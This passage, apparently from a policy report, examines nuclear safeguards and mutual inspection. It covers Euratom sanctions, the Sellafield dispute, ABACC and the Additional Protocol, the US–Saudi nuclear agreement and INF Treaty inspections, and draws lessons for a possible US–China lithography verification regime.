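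No public complaint from ABACC about the panels is known. Perhaps its Argentine inspectors were too accommodating, or perhaps they thought the measurements were good enough. They also had a reason to sympathise, since Argentina has its own enrichment technology to protect. Inspectors would face a similar problem if they could look at a lithography machine's logs but not at the machine, and American and Chinese chipmakers would both want that restriction.

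### Euratom's sanctions

Euratom can punish operators, and it publishes its decisions. Under Article 83 of its treaty, the European Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. It imposed at least five sanctions between 1990 and 2021. (The Commission's file numbers suggest that there were other cases in the mid-1990s.)

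| Year | Operator | What went wrong | Who noticed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels, Lingen, Germany | Enriched uranium sent to the United States by mistake | American recipient | Four months' administration |
| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | Unrecorded transfers and poor measurements | Euratom inspectors, then the operator | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa, Juzbado, Spain | Uranium sent to the United States by mistake | American recipient | Warning |
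| 2006 | British Nuclear Group, Sellafield | Inadequate accounting and reporting | Euratom inspectors | Warning, repealed in 2009 |
| 2021 | CTN research centre, Portugal | Unreliable accounts and a late, incomplete declaration | Not published | Warning |

In the Lingen case, workers left a pallet in the wrong place. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), an employee assumed its two containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels and loaded them onto an ordinary lorry. The containers held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium material. The boxes were flown from Luxembourg to Seattle, where the company's American parent found them in a routine radiation check on 15 May 1990. The Commission accepted that this was unintentional and not a diversion, but thought a warning too mild. It put the plant's safeguards work under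 administrators who could give orders to the management. They served from 21 August to 21 December, according to the European Court of Justice. Such an appointment needs the consent of the country concerned, which the German government gave by letter (European Commission, 1990).

Almost the same error occurred in Spain seven years later, but the penalty was milder. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 December 1997* (1997) reports that Enusa shipped six drums containing 82 kilograms of uranium to North Carolina with a consignment of empty drums. An internal check had shown that the six were missing from their usual place, but the employee in charge deleted them from the inventory list, so the list matched the drums that remained. The American recipient discovered the mistake a month after the drums left. The Commission issued only a warning, noting that the plant had given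 no serious trouble since 1986 and that its procedures would have prevented the error if staff had followed them. These are sensible reasons for a lighter penalty, though a suspicious outsider might note that the deleted entries made the Spanish case worse in one respect.

Inspectors did better at Dounreay, in Scotland. They told the operator about unrecorded transfers after a stocktaking in March 1991, and again after changes to the plant in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992). Another stocktaking in November showed an unacceptably large amount of uranium unaccounted for, and the operator shut the plant down. After the plant was washed out, a new count put the figure within measurement error. The Commission issued a warning and demanded a report before the plant restarted. In the most recent case, *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802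 of 10 June 2021* (2021) gave the Portuguese research centre three months to explain how it had put its accounts right.

### Sellafield

The longest of these disputes concerned an old fuel pond called B30 at Sellafield, in north-west England. The pond held about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, including about 400 kilograms in sludge on the bottom, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield EC versus UK*. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms, so the sludge alone held enough for about 50. The water was too murky and the radiation too strong for inspectors to check the contents properly.

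Euratom inspectors had complained about Sellafield for years, and a Greenpeace briefing cites a legal assessment by the Commission that dated the breaches to the mid-1980s. On 30 March 2004 the Commission imposed binding measures on the United Kingdom over accounting and inspectors' access (European Commission, *Nuclear safeguards*, 2004). Britain replied by the June deadline, but the reply did not satisfy the Commission. The energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said that since 2000 the UK had made "all sorts of commitments - none of which has been respected" (quoted in Mahony, *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*). In September the Commission decided to refer the matter to the Court of Justice (European Commission, *Nuclear safety at Sellafield*, 2004).

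The British government answered that nobody had denied inspectors access and that radiation rules had to protect them like anyone else. It also pointed out in a parliamentary reply (Hansard, 2004) that Euratom had spent some 2,400 inspection days in the country in 2002, about half of them at Sellafield. Ireland, across the sea from the plant, could do little except write letters. In October 2005, an Irish minister told the Irish parliament that he understood the B30 dispute was continuing and that he had written to the new energy commissioner about it (Oireachtas, 2005).

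The sanction that followed in February 2006 covered accounting and reporting across the Sellafield site. A year earlier, inspectors had found nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, although edie reported that this did not directly prompt the warning. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) made no finding that material had been lost or diverted. But The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that a spokesman admitted the Commission could not be sure what was happening to the material at any given time. The Commission repealed the sanction in August 2009, according to its *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

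### Which complaints hold up

There is little sign that Euratom's inspectors habitually overlook faults. At Dounreay and Sellafield they complained repeatedly about plants that belonged to a large member state. They missed both accidental exports, but the Lingen boxes were gone within three days of being misplaced, and even a very strict inspectorate does not visit every three days. The best evidence on ABACC comes from an outside body, the IAEA, which took part in most of its inspections and concluded for 2024 that the declared material in both countries had remained in peaceful use.

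The complaint that members spare each other is better supported, at least in Europe. If the Greenpeace date is right, B30 was in breach for nearly twenty years before the Commission imposed binding measures, and the later sanction was the mildest available. Part of the delay had a physical cause, because the water was murky and an order from the Commission could not clear it. Still, de Palacio's remark suggests that the Commission had accepted four years of broken promises before it acted. The German company, whose mistake took a week to discover, received a much harsher penalty within three months. Too little information is public to say whether anything similar has happened at ABACC.

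Euratom's resources look adequate, and the shortage is greater at the IAEA, which checks from outside. Euratom inspectors spent about 1,200 days at Sellafield in 2002, as many as the IAEA was spending each year, after the reforms of the 1990s, on all the Euratom countries covered by its 1973 agreement. Worldwide, the IAEA had about 300 inspectors and spent some 14,000 days in the field in 2023, by Marzo's figures, on a budget that member states had refused to increase for several years.

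The best-supported criticism of the regional inspectorates is that their mandates are narrow. Article 77 of the Euratom treaty requires the European Commission to make sure that nuclear material is not diverted from its intended use "as declared by the users", so the Commission checks whether operators do what they said they would. Another article prohibits applying safeguards to material intended for defence, according to a Commission proposal for new safeguards rules. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a British submarine, that the treaty does not cover military uses at all (European Commission, 2007). ABACC's agreement does cover military activities, but it also relies mainly on declarations.

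The IAEA had the same weakness. Writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1997), Fischer complained of "mufomania", an obsession with material unaccounted for at declared plants. He argued that a cheat was much more likely to build a secret plant than to take small amounts of plutonium from an inspected one. Iraq did build a secret programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The inspectors could in theory have asked for special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely used that power. Lawyers still disagree about how far it reaches. Laura Rockwood, a former head of safeguards in the IAEA's legal office, argues that the standard agreement already allows the agency to look for undeclared material. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* objects that the agreement contains no procedure for this except special inspections, and that governments would hardly have written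 the Additional Protocol if the power had already existed.

### Why a clean record settles little

Defenders of regional inspection reply that neighbours have good reason to be strict, since Argentina would be the first to worry if Brazil built a bomb. In the same IAEA Bulletin article, Fischer wrote that nobody doubted the political effectiveness of "neighbours watching over neighbours". He was willing to leave less sensitive plants mainly to regional inspectors, provided the IAEA could continuously check that they were doing the job. In *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, Kilb (2015), a Euratom official, points instead to Euratom's legal powers, which ordinary international organisations lack.

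The temptation is to settle the argument with the record: ABACC has inspected for more than three decades and found no diversion, so it must be working. A short calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in any year there is a chance c that a member cheats, and a chance d that inspectors catch the cheating and report it. The chance of a clean record over n years is then

(1 − c × d)ⁿ

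If strict inspectors would report 90 percent of violations and members had a 1 percent chance of cheating in any year, the chance of 33 years without a reported violation would be about 74 percent. The chance would be the same if lenient inspectors would report only 20 percent of violations and members had a 4.5 percent chance of cheating, because the two rates multiply to 0.009 in both cases. An outsider can therefore learn something about the product of the two rates from the record, but nothing about either rate separately. Deterrence makes it even harder to infer leniency from the record, since strict inspectors may be the reason nobody cheats.

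Small faults are more informative, because every large plant occasionally mislabels a container or loses track of a transfer. Inspectors who never report such faults are either not looking for them or not disclosing them. Euratom's embarrassing cases are therefore better evidence of strictness than ABACC's clean annual statements. Outsiders also lack a standard for judging either body. Marzo complains that the IAEA says it takes a regional system's effectiveness into account but has never published guidelines on what makes one effective.

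### Partners and rivals

The idea that former rivals inspect each other strictly also depends on how much rivalry is left. When Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC in July 1991, they had been telling each other about advances in uranium enrichment for several years, and in March they had signed the treaty that founded a South American common market. Euratom was founded alongside Europe's common market. Members of both bodies had growing reasons to trust each other and to avoid embarrassing each other.

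American and Chinese inspectors would be less likely than those in a regional inspectorate to overlook faults out of goodwill, because their countries have fewer reasons to be lenient with each other. An American inspector who found an undeclared machine in a Chinese fab would probably be promoted for it. Inspections should also be adequately funded, although each government could limit how many of the other's inspectors it admits.

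Rivalry offers less protection against a decision by senior officials to keep quiet. Two governments that distrust each other may still want to save a trade truce, or may each have something to hide. Rivalry would also probably narrow the inspectors' mandate. West Germany and Italy objected to Soviet citizens in their civil nuclear plants, and Brazil hid its centrifuges even from an agency it had agreed to admit. Washington would be at least as reluctant to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plant in Arizona, and Beijing would restrict American officials in return. The inspectors might then be strict about every machine they were allowed to see, but never get into a building with a dozen undeclared ones.

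## Have other governments accepted mutual inspection as sufficient?

Governments that sell nuclear technology have had to decide how far to rely on ABACC's inspections. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), then 46 states that coordinated their rules on nuclear exports, revised its guidelines for selling equipment that enriches uranium or separates plutonium from spent fuel. Such equipment can produce material for a bomb, so the group wanted buyers to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil had refused to sign one, but they had been inspecting each other through ABACC for twenty years.

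### What the suppliers agreed

Under the old guidelines, suppliers were only supposed to "exercise restraint" in selling this equipment. Members argued for seven years before agreeing on more precise terms at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Under the new paragraph 6(c), a supplier should approve a sale only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, the standard IAEA agreement covering all of a country's nuclear material. The buyer should also have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", be carrying out suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a "regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the IAEA's Board of Governors. Argentina and Brazil qualified under this alternative through ABACC.

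The words "pending this" allowed governments that disagreed about ABACC to agree to the same sentence. Argentina and Brazil could accept them because the paragraph sets no deadline and does not oblige a buyer to start negotiating a protocol. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (2012), read the words as expressing hope that both countries would eventually conclude protocols, or at least adopt the most important parts of one. Journalists and campaign groups argued over whether ABACC was equivalent to a protocol, but the paper replies that the suppliers had never said it was.

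The decision is weaker evidence of outside approval than it looks, because the group decides by consensus. Argentina and Brazil, whose inspections were in question, are both members and could block any rule they disliked. In *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, Hibbs (2012) attributes the exception to objections from a few countries, particularly Brazil. Some of the other 44 governments may have trusted ABACC, and others may have accepted the exception so that there would be a rule at all. The compromise also required cooperation with the IAEA and approval from its Board, so the group did not accept mutual inspection alone.

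The guidelines are also not legally binding, as the Arms Control Association (2026), an American non-profit, points out.

### Why ABACC earned only partial credit

The three authors of the 2012 article knew the subject from the inside. Goorevich chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, Carlson had run Australia's safeguards office, and Jonas had been general counsel of the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. Their argument has five steps:

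1. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. Outsiders therefore need to know that the declared material is still in peaceful use, and also that no other material exists.
2. Mutual inspection under ABACC gives more confidence about declared plants than a comprehensive safeguards agreement would give by itself.
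3. The agreement between ABACC, its two members and the IAEA gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared places, except through a special inspection.
4. The Additional Protocol does give the IAEA such a right.
5. ABACC therefore cannot replace a protocol, however well it inspects, and falls short of the assurance that other governments expect.

The second step has the least evidence behind it. The article reports that the suppliers accepted ABACC's claim to provide extra assurance and that no problems had come up in the agreement's history, but a clean record is weak evidence of strict inspection. Some lawyers would dispute the third step because they read the standard agreement more broadly, but a legal power may not help much if it can't be used in practice. In the 1990s, American aerial photographs showed that North Korea was hiding evidence of reprocessing. The IAEA asked for a special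 inspection, North Korea refused, and the IAEA could only report the refusal to its Board.

Jonas and colleagues concede that mutual inspection provides indirect evidence about hidden plants. If Argentina, after years inside Brazilian facilities, is confident that Brazil has no secret programme, other governments can take some comfort. However, Argentina may be less confident than it says in public. Hibbs reports that Argentine officials privately told foreign counterparts they were troubled by Brazil's resistance to the protocol because, they said, ABACC has no short-notice inspections. ABACC does inspect declared plants unannounced, so the officials presumably meant short-notice access to other sites. Outsiders who heard only the official statements would not have known about these concerns.

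The article finds ABACC inadequate but still concludes that it satisfies the suppliers' rule. These findings are compatible because the suppliers were deciding whether a buyer would misuse a plant they had sold it, and such a plant would normally be declared. Argentina and Brazil also already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, so a sale would have added less to what they could do in secret than a sale to a newcomer would. According to the article, the group might not accept another regional arrangement without a similar history.

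### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA's members approved the protocol in 1997, largely because of Iraq's secret programme. Iraqi scientists had enriched uranium at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings that the inspection agreement did not cover.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, relevant imports and research that uses no nuclear material, as well as its nuclear material. The IAEA can also ask for "complementary access" to undeclared places, for example to take environmental samples that might contain traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors do not have unlimited access, but a state that refuses a request can be found non-compliant.

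South Korea's history shows how much difference an Additional Protocol can make. Beginning in 1994, other governments gave the IAEA information about a South Korean programme to enrich uranium with lasers. In 1997 the IAEA found particles of plutonium in samples from one location. South Korea denied any undeclared work for nearly a decade and turned down an informal request to see the laser equipment. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and six months later the IAEA reported to its Board that South Korea had failed to declare both uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The IAEA already had these clues, but the protocol gave it a legal right to follow them up. Canada and Sweden disclosed old activities of their own because they expected the IAEA to apply the protocol rigorously.

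### The two grades of conclusion

The IAEA's annual Safeguards Statement reflects this difference in access by giving one conclusion for *declared* material and another for *all* material. Only a state with an Additional Protocol can receive the conclusion for all material, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion.

Signing a protocol is not enough to earn a state the higher grade. Nuclear Engineering International reports that for 2024 the IAEA gave the lower grade to 61 states that had protocols but were still being evaluated, and to 31 states with comprehensive agreements and no protocol. A state can also miss the higher grade through no fault of its own. According to the European Union, Ukraine missed it again for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

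The latest statement, for 2025, gave 75 states the broader conclusion, while 63 others with protocols were still under evaluation. Argentina and Brazil cannot be in either group because neither has a protocol in force. They could have received at most the declared-material conclusion, the same as for 2024.

ABACC does not affect this grade. After more than thirty years of mutual inspection, Argentina and Brazil get the same wording as a state that has no protocol and has never let a neighbour inspect anything. The European Union calls protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material, and its members have accepted them even though Euratom inspects their plants.

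### Why Argentina and Brazil refuse

Brazil objects mainly on grounds of fairness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and Brazil argues that they are failing to do so while asking everyone else to accept more intrusive inspection. The nuclear powers have protocols too, but only for their civil programmes. Brazil also says that a protocol would cost money and hold back its nuclear industry.

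Argentina's difficulties are partly practical. Its officials have told American counterparts that the biggest obstacle may be preparing the longer declaration, which took five years or more in other countries with complex nuclear industries. Argentina may also be unwilling to sign unless Brazil does. Both governments say that ABACC and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region together give other countries enough assurance, though they do not claim that ABACC replaces a protocol. They are right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require one.

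A government could reasonably refuse a concession for these reasons, but they do not help outsiders find out whether a hidden plant exists, even if those outsiders fully accept Brazil's complaint. The United States and China would also struggle to make the fairness argument, because in a lithography regime the two strongest powers would be keeping everyone else out.

There is little sign that either country is moving towards a protocol. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, Argentina (2026) asked to add "voluntary" to a paragraph about the protocol and to replace "assurance" with "confidence". It also wanted to delete a phrase urging states to conclude protocols "as soon as possible", and to add a paragraph on bilateral and regional verification. Brazil has made no publicly known move either, and the Arms Control Association says the United States still encourages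 both to sign.

A trade negotiation might put more pressure on Argentina. Its government wants a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States by the end of 2026, according to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026). US law now generally requires a protocol for new agreements of this kind. The president can waive the requirement by sending Congress a report justifying the exception, as Trump did for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

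### The US–Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, together with a bilateral safeguards agreement. Saudi Arabia had refused the Additional Protocol for years, and *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the administration offered the bilateral agreement in its place. The stakes are higher than in an ordinary reactor sale because the deal could allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study, at first up to 5 percent and possibly later up to 20, and Saudi leaders have threatened to build a bomb if Iran does.

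Carlson, by then a senior fellow at a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, objected before either text was public. In The Korea Times' *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, he wrote that no country has a legitimate reason to refuse the protocol, and that asking for more limited safeguards suggests a wish to keep nuclear options open. By his count, 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities have accepted it. He also thought the concession would make it harder to persuade Iran to accept stricter verification. His position here is stricter than in his earlier article with Jonas and Goorevich, which gave ABACC some credit. Taken literally, his objection also applies to Argentina and Brazil, although he did not name them among the countries holding out.

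The administration sent the texts to Congress on 24 August. They show that the safeguards agreement is bilateral mainly in that the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated it. The IAEA will carry out the inspections, and neither country will inspect the other's plants under the agreement. The IAEA's Board has to approve the agreement before any cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of "covered sites", where the joint work takes place, a description of each building, and a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. Inspectors can enter these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can take environmental samples.

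At the covered sites, then, the agreement goes further than Saudi Arabia's existing obligations. Elsewhere it adds very little. It would not cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does alone, and it appears to give no right to visit undeclared places. If a visit to a covered site fails to settle a question, the two governments promise only to consult the IAEA about how to settle it. This might matter in practice, because the administration's own assessment notes that Saudi Arabia declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. (The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations.)

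| | ABACC and the IAEA | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The other country's inspectors, and the IAEA | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Places covered | Declared nuclear plants and material | Also mines, workshops and research sites | Sites of joint US–Saudi work |
| Undeclared places | Special inspections only | Complementary access | No new right of access apparent |
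| Highest IAEA conclusion | Declared material | All material | Declared material |

Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the two agreements as upholding "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In its assessment, the administration more modestly promises "added confidence" that nobody will divert material to a bomb. Inspections could reasonably provide that confidence, but only about material the IAEA already knows about. Supporters of the deal also argue that Russia or China would otherwise sell Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has yet sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, and that the 2011 guidelines also apply to them.

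The guidelines also apply to the United States, and the unclassified assessment does not discuss how the deal fits them. A lawyer might argue that an agreement the IAEA carries out with its Board's approval counts as a suitable safeguards agreement. But the 2011 exception requires a regional arrangement, which Saudi Arabia lacks, and the words "pending this" imply that a protocol will follow. The Arms Control Association's issue brief *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other countries may now ask for the same terms. The association opposes the deal and wants Congress to block it or add conditions, so its forecast deserves more caution than its account of the text. Two side letters remain classified and may contain further terms on enrichment.

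Congress has not stopped the agreement. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that on 8 December the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to block it. A few days earlier, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect later that month. Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition.

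### How much credit a lithography regime could expect

Other governments gave ABACC partial recognition in 2011. By then Argentina and Brazil had two decades of practice, and the IAEA had been inspecting alongside ABACC since 1994. A US–China regime would start with neither. If American and Chinese inspectors began in 2028 and earned trust at the same pace, they would get partial recognition in 2048, when chipmakers might no longer use the machines that the regime was set up to count.

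The suppliers also never had to judge mutual inspection by itself. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted ABACC without the IAEA, but their wording suggests they would have refused. A lithography regime with no outside inspector would require other governments to trust it more than the suppliers trusted ABACC, with less reason to do so.

A US–China regime could bring in an outside inspector and still leave open the main question of whether undeclared sites exist, as the Saudi agreement does. If Washington and Beijing invited engineers from a neutral country to check every declared lithography machine at a day's notice, the findings might be excellent evidence about those machines. But unless the engineers could also ask to enter an undeclared building that was drawing as much electricity as a fab, they could report only on declared machines, however independent they were.

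## What assured allies when Washington and Moscow inspected each other?

The United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent for a US–China lithography regime than Argentina and Brazil, which were reconciling when they began to inspect each other. Washington and Moscow still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other when they agreed to inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and sent inspectors to each other's bases. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

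The Soviet missiles covered by the INF Treaty threatened Western Europe and East Asia much more than the United States, so the governments most exposed to Soviet cheating were not parties to it. Moscow had wanted a multilateral treaty that would also bind West Germany, which had its own missiles. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Washington insisted on a bilateral treaty to keep strategic questions under national control. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, separately promised to scrap his country's missiles.

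### Soviet inspectors in allied countries

The United States had missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, and was preparing a base for more at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands. A treaty between Washington and Moscow could not by itself give Soviet officers the right to enter those countries. The five governments therefore signed a separate agreement with the United States on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense has put it online as the *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*.

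The Soviet Union gave the United States at least 16 hours' notice that inspectors were coming to the Netherlands, and the United States had to tell the Dutch government immediately, with the inspectors' names and flight plan. The Dutch had 90 minutes to approve the flight to Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. There, Dutch and American officials could examine the team's equipment together and impound anything the inspectors did not need. Once the team named the base it wanted to see, the Dutch chose the route and had to help get the inspectors there within nine hours. Dutch officials could join the American escorts.

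The inspectors had 24 hours at the base. If something puzzled them, they asked an escort to photograph it, and each side could keep a copy. They then wrote a report of what they had counted and measured, and the Americans could add comments. Neither the inspectors nor the escorts could judge whether the United States had complied, because the two governments reserved that decision for themselves.

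The hosts had some powers. They could object to an inspector with a criminal record or a previous expulsion, and have anyone who broke the rules removed from the list of inspectors. The United States also needed their consent before proposing or accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them. But they had no seat on the Special Verification Commission, where Washington and Moscow discussed doubts about compliance, and the agreement did not entitle them to the inspectors' reports. The United States had to brief a host after an inspection only if the host asked.

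A host also saw the less important half of the process. In the summer of 1988 a Soviet team visited Woensdrecht and confirmed that it held no American missiles, which the Dutch already knew. What the Dutch needed to know was whether the Soviet Union was destroying its SS-20s, mobile missiles that carried three warheads each and could reach targets throughout Western Europe. Only Americans inspected those. (Germany later saw both halves. After unification in 1990 it had former American and former Soviet missile sites on its territory, and it escorted inspectors from both sides.)

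Allies learned something from the declarations the two powers exchanged. The American one listed 120 Pershing II missiles deployed in West Germany, 12 more than the official figure of 108. The extra missiles were reserves, but Richter notes that the American total caused some concern in the West German government. A lithography declaration might similarly surprise US allies.

When the two powers disagreed, they settled the matter between themselves. American inspectors watched the gates around the clock at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that still made a long-range missile similar to the SS-20. In March 1989 the Soviets refused to let them use a new X-ray scanner on three railcars carrying missile stages, because the two sides had not yet agreed that it was ready. The Americans could inspect the cars only by eye and by hand. The American secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister,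 experts met for five days, and the Soviets accepted the scanner in return for some changes to how the Americans used it. The compromise was probably reasonable, but no ally had a say in it.

Allies got their assurance in these years from the bilateral inspections, second-hand through Washington. They had fairly good reasons to accept it. The United States had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Western Europe, within range of the SS-20s, so it wanted to catch any cheating. The evidence was also unusually clear, because inspectors watched crews crush, burn or blow up the missiles. By the end of May 1991 the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets 230. A lithography regime would rarely produce such clear evidence, because most of the machines would keep running after the inspectors left.

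### Japan and the missiles in Asia

Japan had no American missiles of this kind, so it had no part in the host agreement. It influenced the treaty earlier, when Washington was deciding which Soviet missiles the treaty should cover.

Japanese leaders had worried since at least 1983 that the Soviet Union would move its SS-20 missiles from Europe to Siberia. On 6 February 1986 President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone that he was inclined to propose eliminating the missiles in Europe first and cutting those in Asia by half. *Nakasone gov't in 80s feared loss of 'nuclear umbrella'* (Japan Press Weekly, 2018) reports this letter and the Japanese response from declassified diplomatic files.

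The draft looked much better from Washington than from Tokyo. The Soviet Union had 441 SS-20s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Seeks Mid-Range Missile Ban in Europe, Asia* (1986), and about 170 of them were in Asia. If it removed all the European ones and half the Asian ones, about 85 would remain:

(441 − 85) / 441 ≈ 81 percent

American envoys could therefore present the plan as an 80 percent cut worldwide. For Japan it was a 50 percent cut, and it might not have removed the threat to any Japanese city. Edward Rowny, whom Reagan had sent to consult Asian governments, mentioned one possible solution in his report, included in the National Security Archive's *Allied Views on a Response to Gorbachev* (1986). The Soviet Union would keep the remaining missiles at Novosibirsk, Barnaul and Kansk, and the two powers would label them neither European nor Asian. All three sites are within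 5,000 kilometres of Tokyo, roughly the range of an SS-20.

Nakasone replied on 10 February that the plan could weaken Japanese confidence in American nuclear protection. The foreign ministry feared that if some missiles stayed in Asia, Moscow might later offer to remove them in return for the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from the region, such as cruise missiles on ships. A public argument about those ships might also expose secret agreements that had let the United States bring nuclear weapons into Japan. The ministry told its ambassador in Washington to press for zero missiles in Asia.

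Japan got what it wanted within two weeks. Rowny recommended that Reagan restate his commitment to eliminating the missiles worldwide, and on 22 February Reagan promised Nakasone that he would propose eliminating them in both Europe and Asia by the end of 1989. In an oral history, Rowny recalled that Secretary of State George Shultz thought this would endanger the negotiations, but that Reagan overruled him after reading Nakasone's cable. Rowny had recommended the change himself, so he may have remembered the decision as simpler than it was. An official told the Los Angeles Times that White House aides had combined parts of three options.

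The promise did not hold for long. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev settled on a formula that would remove the missiles from Europe but leave the Soviet Union 100 warheads in Asia. Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads only in July 1987, in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan welcomes Soviet arms offer* (1987) reported that Japanese officials had not expected this, and that one of them thought Gorbachev was doing it because he badly needed a summit with Reagan. That December, Rowny told reporters that Soviet officials had indicated that pressure from China, Japan and South Korea "had some effect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty* (1987). Japan got its demand into the negotiations by consulting Washington, but meeting it required a Soviet decision.

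The final treaty has no exception for Asia. Article I, as reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), requires each party to eliminate its missiles and "not have such systems thereafter". Rowny said the Asian governments had also argued that a total ban would be easier to verify, and they were right. If allowed 100 warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s, along with the crews, spare parts and repair shops. Anyone who photographed an SS-20 would then have had to show that it was not one of the 33, whereas under a total ban one clear photograph of a missile after the deadline would have been enough to show a violation.

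A lithography agreement would face the same choice. An outsider could easily monitor a rule that China must have no EUV machines, because a single one would break it. If the rule were a cap of 300 immersion DUV machines, an outsider who heard about a machine in Wuhan could not tell whether the cap had been exceeded without the full list. Governments that wanted a simple rule would have to ask for it, as Japan did, before the two powers signed.

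### The 9M729

The treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years. After that right ended on 31 May 2001, the parties still had satellites, other intelligence, and a commission that either side could convene. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, no one had recent inspection data to check the charge against.

Washington raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and made it public in July 2014. Its allies took more than four years to endorse the accusation fully. The table draws on the German government's answers to questions from members of parliament, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorwürfe der Nichteinhaltung des INF-Vertrags für nukleare Mittelstreckensysteme* (2018); an analysis from SWP, a Berlin research institute; and Eckel's *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* (2018).

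| Date | What Washington disclosed | What allies said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Russia had broken the treaty with a cruise missile, which Washington did not name | NATO leaders called on Russia to comply |
| Late 2017 | A briefing for NATO defence ministers, then the missile's Russian name | A Russian missile system raised "serious concerns" |
| October 2018 | New findings, presented to NATO defence ministers | Ministers again called on Russia to comply |
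| 27 November 2018 | | The Netherlands could confirm the violation independently |
| 30 November 2018 | How Russia had tested the missile | |
| 4 December 2018 | | Allies "have concluded" that the missile violated the treaty |

Russia denied until 2017 that the missile existed, and then denied that it could fly more than 500 kilometres. Outsiders found the dispute hard to judge because so much depended on the missile's range. A satellite can photograph a launcher, but a missile's size gives only a rough idea of how far it can fly.

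According to the American account, Russia could have hidden the violation by testing the missile from two kinds of launcher. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. According to the ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2018), Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal on its own, so an ally could recognise the violation only if it knew about both tests and could tell that they involved the same missile.

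It is less clear what the allies saw in private. Eckel cites a *Der Spiegel* report, based on unnamed sources, that American officials had shared satellite images of a flight and evidence about the Russian companies that built the missile. The German government refused to tell parliament what it knew, even in classified form, because disclosure might damage cooperation with foreign intelligence services. It added that the two parties had agreed to keep the commission's talks confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says the commission had met in November 2016, for the first time since 2003, but made no progress.

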